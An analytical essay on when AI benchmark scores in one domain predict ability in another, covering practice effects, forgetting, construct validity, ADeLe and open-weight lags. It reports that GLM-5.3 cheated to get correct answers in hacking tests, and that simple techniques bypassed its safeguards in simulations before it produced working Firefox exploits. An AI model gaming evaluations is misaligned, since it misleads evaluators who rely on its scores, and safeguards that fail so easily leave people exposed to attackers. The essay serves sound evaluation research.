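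Some of the skill an AI system shows may come from other software. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but were able to complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, links GPT-6 Astra's skill with robots to a jump in spatial reasoning, which OpenAI had advertised with 3D models of a house and a car transmission. Outsiders don't know how much OpenAI trained its AI models for robotics or 3D modeling. If OpenAI did no robot training, this would be an impressive case of transfer.

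For proteins, oaoage mentions OpenAI's warning that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmarks. But Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, found no sign that OpenAI had trained GPT-6.2 on large numbers of protein sequences. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* explains that the company trained an earlier model, GPT-4b micro, specially on proteins, so nobody would take that model's skill with proteins as a sign of general ability.

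However a general-purpose model was trained, no memory expert has a range of exceptional skills comparable to the model's. We therefore can't conclude from the memory expert SF, who was good at only one thing, that such a model is too.

### Below the human average

Outside his speciality, SF had only the ordinary memory he started with. He repeated about as many consonants as most people do, so their scores could have predicted his. The ten experts who memorised snowflakes did exactly as well as their controls.

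An AI system has no ordinary human abilities to fall back on. When Artificial Analysis had models use a robot to move laundry from a chair into a washing machine, none finished with a single item in the machine. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack. Most adults could do both jobs without practice. The robot may be part of the problem, since a person who had to control its three-fingered hands by writing code might fail too.

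In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 suggests why people have such a dependable minimum level of ability. In this account, how well a person or model handles a new situation depends on how much earlier learning or evolution has prepared them for similar ones. Evolution prepared people very well for changes in their physical surroundings but hardly at all for new mathematics. A language model has been prepared differently, so it can be excellent at mathematics and very bad at doing laundry.

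The human average is therefore a sensible first guess at how well a memory expert will do at an untested skill. It is a poor guess for a model, and other models' results are a better guide. All the models that Artificial Analysis tested could walk the robot to its goal, and none could do the laundry. If a developer releases a similar model, those failures are better evidence of how it will do at laundry than a perfect score on the abacus would be.

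### How new training damages old skills

SF's digit practice left his consonant span unchanged, but additional training can make a neural network worse at things it could already do. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe.

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, and many tasks use the same parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the error on the current examples. If those examples are all about mathematics, the adjustments are calculated without measuring their effect on the network's performance on legal questions.

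An invented network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, both starting at zero, shows how this happens. For Task 1, the network's answer is *a* + *b*, and the right answer is 2. For Task 2, its answer is *a*, and the right answer is 3. Training on Task 1 changes both parameters equally, because both contribute equally to the error. Training on Task 2 changes only *a*.

| Training | *a* | *b* | Task 1 answer (should be 2) | Task 2 answer (should be 3) |
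|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Task 1, then Task 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Task 2, then Task 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Both together | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

After learning Task 2, the network misses Task 1 by 2, as much as it did before any training. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 solves both. It forgot Task 1 because the later training included no examples of it. When it learns the tasks in the opposite order, it forgets less, missing Task 2 by only 0.5.

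Real models sometimes lose an earlier skill when they learn a new one, and sometimes keep it. Yang and colleagues' model lost much of its science score when it was trained on mathematics afterwards, but kept it when the two subjects were mixed. The training method also matters. Huan and colleagues' model got worse at following instructions only when it was trained to imitate worked solutions. Some of these losses may just reflect changes in formatting.

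Developers, unlike SF, can guard against losing old skills by mixing old material into the new training, retesting those skills, and going back to an earlier copy if something has gone wrong. But someone who knows only that a model has had extra training in medicine can't assume that its law score hasn't fallen. With SF, it was reasonable to assume that digit practice would at worst leave his other skills unchanged.

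### Thirty card games and twelve-hour tasks

SF learned during the same sessions that measured his digit span. A released AI model usually can't learn this way, because its parameters stay fixed while customers use it. It can still refer to what happened earlier in a task, and it can write notes or code for later. This kind of learning doesn't overwrite old skills, but the model loses what it learned if it loses the notes.

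In July 2026, two groups published apparently conflicting results about learning through practice within a week of each other. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that models did not improve over 10 or 30 plays of Earthborne Rangers, in an experiment called EBR-bench. Only the last fifth of the plays counted, so the models could use the rest to experiment. Newer models scored a little higher than older ones, but only because they started higher.

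The models kept making the same basic mistakes. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of damage per round, and a player who moves at random takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1. The models also experimented very little with their decks, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. There are 32 broad types of deck, but each model's most common type accounted for at least half of its practice plays.

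Epoch AI had no data on how quickly people learn the game. Its expert score came from one experienced player, and it roughly guessed that beginners would achieve 0 to 8 of the 21 objectives. Mastering it can take a person dozens of plays, so we don't know how much an ordinary player would improve in ten plays.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) reports steady improvement instead. Five models worked for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, which included improving software, writing computer-checked proofs and playing games. Human experts needed 57 hours per task on average. Opus 4.8's average score rose from 39.0 after two hours to 51.3 after twelve, and GPT-5.5's rose from 36.8 to 48.4. Both models also played Earthborne Rangers, so the conflicting results must come from the tests.

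| | EBR-bench | EdgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Plays the same game again from the start | Keeps working on the same task |
| What it can carry forward | Its notes | Notes, code, unfinished work and feedback |
| What counts as the score | The result of each play | The best result so far |
| Feedback | What happens in the game | Tests, plus a judge's scores or comments on submitted work |

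A best-so-far score can rise without any learning. If a player's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 10 on every play, their expected score stays at 7, but their expected best score rises from 7 after one play to about 9.5 after ten and 9.8 after thirty. If Epoch AI had plotted best scores, this player would have seemed to be learning.

ByteDance Seed found that the average best-so-far score closely follows a formula:

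score = ceiling / (1 + (T / time)^β)

Here T is the time at which the score reaches half its ceiling, and β controls how steeply it rises. If T is one hour and β is 1, a model reaches 67% of its ceiling after two hours and 92% after twelve. The formula is useful for forecasting, since fitting it to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour curve well. But the good fit isn't strong evidence of learning, because a best-so-far score can only rise and must level off near its ceiling. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well.

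The better evidence comes from an experiment on 17 tasks. Opus 4.8 either worked for 12 hours without a break or made six separate two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. It averaged 43.0 with continuous work and 36.1 with separate attempts, so luck can't explain all of the improvement.

However, the continuous run kept both its unfinished work and anything it had learned. A person who spends 12 hours on an essay will probably write a better one than someone who has to throw the draft away every two hours, even if neither becomes a better writer. To separate the two effects, researchers could delete the model's work but let it keep its notes.

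EBR-bench tests whether experience improves the next fresh attempt, while EdgeBench mainly tests whether more time improves one piece of work. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement between them. SF's training was more like EBR-bench, because every string of digits was new and he kept only what he had learned.

Feedback may also explain some of the difference. In one EdgeBench task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal, and only 27 of its 224 submissions clearly improved its best score. But the judge scored each part of the analysis separately, so the agent could see that its estimates of the source's speed and separation were weakest, and it concentrated on those. In Earthborne Rangers, by contrast, a poor score doesn't show whether the deck or the play caused it.

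EdgeBench includes eight games that change from run to run, and these are more like EBR-bench. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both reached about 39 out of 100 on them. These are also best-so-far scores, and the comparison with fresh starts gives only an average over its 17 tasks, so we can't tell whether either model improved at the games.

Written advice does help. When Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide for Earthborne Rangers, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a later guide with more specific instructions helped more. So part of the models' difficulty must be working out good advice for themselves.

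The two students in Kliegl and colleagues' study also learned a ready-made method quickly, but they needed far more practice to use it at speed. A model can use notes to carry a method from one attempt to the next, but notes can't make it more fluent if its parameters don't change. Code can make up for some of this lack of fluency, because a program that moves a robot's hand correctly once can do it again. The models in the robot test could keep their code. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes alone don't show how much its practice helped, though.

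Newer models may also be better learners. ByteDance Seed estimates that learning speed doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. It measured how much models gained in two hours on 18 tasks where their first attempts had scored about the same. A more capable model might gain more simply because it gets more done in two hours. Epoch AI, however, saw no increase in learning over roughly the same period.

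GPT-6 Astra's success with the secret ARC-AGI-3 games is more convincing evidence of learning during a task. But people need only minutes for those games, while a single play of Earthborne Rangers takes them two to four hours. Success at these short games does not show that a model can improve at a long game over dozens of plays, as SF improved over hundreds of hours of practice.

### Who knows what the model practised?

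Chase and Ericsson knew that SF had practised only digits, and it was equally clear what AlphaGo had trained on. But outsiders usually have to guess which tasks are new to a general-purpose model.

Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers partly because few people know it, and takes the poor results as evidence that models are still limited by their training data. This is plausible, but Epoch AI also says that the boundaries of that data have become harder to understand as companies spend billions of dollars on it. An obscure test also may not stay unfamiliar to models for long. shash42 argues that developers no longer need a benchmark's questions to train for it, because they can create similar material from a description.

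Tu found a way to detect one kind of training from a model's answers. The test uses 668 proteins from bacteria and similar organisms, all from families that scientists have barely studied, so a model could not have learned much about them from papers. It gives the model the beginning of a protein and asks for the next amino acid, then repeats this with a copy whose amino acids have been shuffled. Guessing common amino acids works equally well on both versions, so a model can do better on the real one only if it knows something about how proteins are put together.

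| Model | Real minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 |
| ProGen3-3B (specialised protein model) | 32.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones. It and the other recent Claude models did better on families with more known proteins, as we would expect if they had learned from the sequences themselves. The models could also continue 56 proteins that became public only in August 2026, after their training data ended, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

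Tu's results suggest that much of the Claude models' improvement on this test came from training on proteins. The models also improved in many other fields over the same period, so someone who saw only their scores might attribute the improvement to a growing general ability.

GPT-6.2 Astra's result makes OpenAI's protein designs more surprising, because it suggests that the model did not have the same preparation. The result also fits the main laboratory test, in which GPT-6.2 designed the shapes and specialised models supplied the amino acids. But a test of guessing the next amino acid can't detect every kind of preparation. OpenAI could have trained GPT-6.2 on protein shapes, or rewarded it for successful designs, without making it good at this task.

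## When does a score in one domain support a conclusion about another?

Suppose a bank wants an AI model to review contracts, and knows only that the model scored 90% on a set of mathematics problems. That score is a good reason to use the model only if four things are true. The model must have reached its correct answers by solving the problems. The problems must be a fair sample of mathematics. Models that are good at mathematics must also tend to be good at law. And skill with legal questions must carry over to reviewing real contracts.

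Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. The first failed for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model cheated in tests of its hacking skills by the security company Irregular. The model also succeeded at multistage attacks in a separate evaluation, so it had real skill, but a count of its correct answers would have included those it got by cheating.

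### Construct validity

Researchers can't observe mathematical ability directly, so they infer it from a model's answers. Psychologists call an inferred quantity like this a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct its makers say it does.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns's master's thesis at Oxford, uses two checks from psychology. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If two mathematics tests correlated no more strongly with each other than with a history quiz, we would have no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

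The benchmarks that Epoch AI compared pass the first check easily and the second only narrowly, with a median correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. The small difference is a problem for anyone who wants to measure mathematics in particular, but it helps the bank, because a mathematics score should predict a law score better when it depends less on anything specific to mathematics.

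Correlations between particular tasks vary much more than these medians suggest. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that involve recalling details from a list, but only 0.11 between a task about sport and a puzzle about who is lying.

### Separating ability from size

Because larger models do better at most things, a general factor may partly reflect size, which factor analysis doesn't take into account. Scaling laws do, since they are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size or the computing power used to train it. But the most relevant version for predicting new benchmarks assumes that each benchmark has no error of its own. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the two approaches:

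ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + the model's own deviation

adjusted score = loading × ability + the test's own error

The adjustment accounts for lucky guesses and for the way scores level off near 100%. The full version includes five abilities, and a test can depend on several of them.

Ordinary factor analysis of these scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. However, a version with the adjusted scores but no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The adjustment therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with little contribution from the size information. The three factors may still have a lot in common, because they can correlate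 with one another.

Kearns then tested how well his statistical model predicts scores on a new task. He hid one task at a time and estimated each AI model's abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to learn how the task related to those abilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the scaling-law version and 3.56 for size alone.

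The improvement from 1.47 to 1.16 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. But size alone gave the worst predictions on all 19 tasks, so if the bank can't test a model on law, the model's scores on other tests are a better guide than its size. These were all multiple-choice tasks from one benchmark, though, so predicting one from another is easier than predicting contract work from mathematics.

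### A worked forecast

The bank can use a correlation to make a forecast. Let A be the model's mathematics score and B its law score, both in standard deviations above or below the average of some group of models. If the correlation between the tests is r, then

expected B = r × A

standard deviation of the forecast error = √(1 − r²)

Suppose the model is two standard deviations above average in mathematics, and r is 0.68, the typical correlation between benchmarks in different categories. Its expected law score is 0.68 × 2, or 1.36 standard deviations above average. The standard deviation of the forecast error is √(1 − 0.68²), or about 0.73. About 95% of such models should score within 1.96 × 0.73, or about 1.44, standard deviations of the forecast, which gives a range from about 0.1 below average to 2.8 above.

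The model has about a 97% chance of being better than average at law, but only about a one in five chance of being as far above average in law as it is in mathematics.

This calculation assumes that the relationship is a straight line, which it won't be if many models score close to full marks on either test. It also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve of the same width for weak and strong models. And it treats 0.68 as an ordinary correlation, although Epoch AI measured rank correlations. This last assumption matters little, because if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.68 corresponds to an ordinary one of about 0.70, which changes the forecast from 1.36 to 1.39. It matters more that 0.68 is a median, so the correlation between the bank's two tests could be well above or below it.

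Targeted training is a more serious problem. Suppose the model is one standard deviation above average in mathematics, so its expected law score is 0.68. Its developer then trains it on problems like those in the mathematics test, which raises A from 1 to 2 without improving its law performance. The bank now forecasts a law score of 1.36, but the expected score is still 0.68. The chance that the true law score is below the bank's 95% range rises from 2.5% to about 15%.

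The correlation already reflects the usual amount of mathematics training, so the forecast accounts for it. The forecast fails when a developer puts unusual effort into one test, just as practice made SF's digit span useless for estimating his intelligence.

### Predicting from what a task demands

A correlation only describes which scores have risen and fallen together in past models. In an essay on why AI researchers should adopt its method, the ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis, which relies on correlations, can miss an ability that every model in a group has, because that ability explains none of the differences between them. The results also change as new models replace old ones. The team makes the same objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

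Its alternative, ADeLe, starts with the tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. For example, ten easy sums marked as one question are harder to get right than a single sum, but they don't need more mathematical ability.

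Each rating runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the model to fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question's demand is 4. To make actual predictions, they trained a statistical program to estimate a model's chance of success from the ratings.

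They measured its predictions by AUROC. Take one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the program had given the first a higher chance of success. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The table shows averages across 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
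|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what the question demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the questions' text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the questions' words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings had little or no advantage on familiar tasks, but they gave the best predictions on new benchmarks. Even there, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by only about 4 percentage points on average.

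We can't compare ADeLe's 0.75 with the correlation of 0.68, because ADeLe predicts which questions one model will get right, while the correlation predicts how models will rank.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for a general audience, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 that Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. The AUROC was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. AUROC also differs from accuracy. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would be 84% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5.

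ADeLe worked less well for the models most like today's. For o1, the strongest model in the study, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which left few failures to learn from. The models they tested are now old, and the study did not cover robots, images or agents that carry out long tasks. Predicting whether an agent could negotiate a contract over several days would require new scales and new data.

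The ratings also help check the second step in the bank's argument, from the questions to the domain. The ADeLe Team checked whether 14 benchmarks measured the abilities they claimed to measure. Nine of them, including the LSAT, the American law school admission test, measured none of those abilities. That doesn't make these tests worthless. A benchmark can fail this check because all its questions need about the same level of the claimed ability, so it can't separate strong models from weak ones.

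### What strengthens the inference

The bank's inference is safest when the two domains require the same abilities at similar levels. A shared label doesn't guarantee this. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one. If the contracts are long and full of cross-references, a test that requires tracking details across long documents may be a better guide than a test with "legal" in its name.

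The bank should also compare each model with others released at about the same time, because newer models do better at almost everything. Scores correlate less strongly within this group, so the forecast will have a wider range, but it will apply to the choice the bank has to make.

The bank should also look for signs that the developer trained the model specially for a well-known mathematics test, such as a much better score on it than on a new or secret test of similar difficulty. If it finds such signs, it should base its forecast on the score from the new or secret test.

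The best option is to test the model on some of the second domain. Suppose law scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across models, and the bank writes 45 legal questions. For a model that gets about half of them right, the typical error from using so few questions is about 7.5 points, or half a standard deviation. The forecast from mathematics had an error of 0.73 standard deviations, so even this short test is more accurate.

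The bank can combine the two estimates by weighting each by 1 divided by its squared error, which gives the short test about 68% of the weight. If the model scores only 0.5 standard deviations above average on the 45 questions, the combined estimate is 0.32 × 1.36 + 0.68 × 0.5, or about 0.8. The 95% range narrows from 1.44 on either side of the estimate to about 0.8 on either side. Most of the estimate would now come from the law questions, even if the developer had trained heavily for the mathematics test.

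This works only if the 45 questions resemble the bank's real contracts. A short test of the wrong thing just adds another weak link.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Governments and security teams face a similar problem with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. When a closed model gains a dangerous skill, they want to know how soon an open-weight model will have it too. The general gap between open and closed models may not apply to every skill.

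*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the general gap between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the gap in cybersecurity at about twice that, using Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

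Some of this difference comes from the methods, since the two figures use different indices and models and were published about seven weeks apart. Raschka's lag also grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight release, and it was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out. Several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind on the same general index when they launched, so a six-month lag in cybersecurity isn't extraordinary.

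Other estimates help a little. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists how far these models lag behind the frontier in several domains, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates the lag in cyber.

| Domain | Lag | Published in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4 months (average since January) | May | Epoch AI |
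| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | July | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | September | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October | Barry |
| General | About 3 months | December | Raschka |

The fairest comparison is between Epoch AI's own figures for how far open-weight models lag, which are 4 months in general and 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. They suggest that these models are further behind in cybersecurity, but an average over several months can differ from the lag of one model. Measuring both lags for the same model on the same day would be better.

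Training for well-known tests may also make the general gap between open and closed models look too small. *How far behind are open models?* compared the two groups on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Heavier training by open-model developers on material like the public tests could explain this difference, but the private benchmarks may also cover different skills.

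A security team that relied on the general figure would probably expect dangerous cyber skills to spread sooner than they do. That mistake is fairly harmless because the team would just prepare too early. In a domain where open-weight models were ahead of their general scores, the same reasoning would leave it unprepared.

### Ruling out danger

A model that is mediocre at most things could still be dangerous at one of them, which matters to a company deciding whether to release it. Suppose a model becomes dangerous in a domain when it is one standard deviation better than the average model there. If we know nothing else about a model, the chance that it reaches this threshold is about 16%. If we learn that it is exactly average in another domain, and the correlation between the two domains is 0.68, the chance falls only to about 9%. If it is one standard deviation below average in the other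 domain, the chance is about 1%.

A 1% chance of disappointment wouldn't stop the bank from buying a model, but a 1% chance of helping someone make a biological weapon might be far too high. The 1% figure also applies only if nobody trained the model specially for the dangerous domain. A specialised protein model may be very good at designing proteins even if it can't answer a single legal question.

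A low score can rule out danger when the dangerous task requires the ability that the test measures. If an attack requires working code and a model can't write any, the model can't carry out the attack alone. This holds only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's ability, and an attacker may be able to supply what the model lacks. Capability is also only part of the risk. The *Nature* version of the ADeLe paper (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) covers only what models can do and leaves safety-related demands for future work. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for also measuring propensities, or what a model tends to do.

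It takes less evidence to justify caution. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), uses one kind of test to draw a broader conclusion. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work on Claude models with safeguards. Since GLM-5.3 can also build complete cyberattacks by itself, the report concludes that the model's release significantly increases what malicious actors can do.

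The first part of this argument is strong. If simple techniques defeat the safeguards in a simulation, real attackers can probably defeat them too, and they can also modify a model they have downloaded. The second part needs more support. A model that agrees to help may still give poor help, and an attacker has to choose a target and avoid detection as well as build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The safeguards' failure rate is therefore a proxy for the danger and doesn't measure how many more attacks will succeed. Independent evidence is also especially valuable here because Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI.

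Epoch AI has since tested GLM-5.3 on real software. Developers of the Firefox web browser sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits would have needed only one click from a victim. This still doesn't measure how many real attacks will succeed, but the argument no longer has to assume that results from simulated tests carry over to software people use, which was one of its weakest steps.
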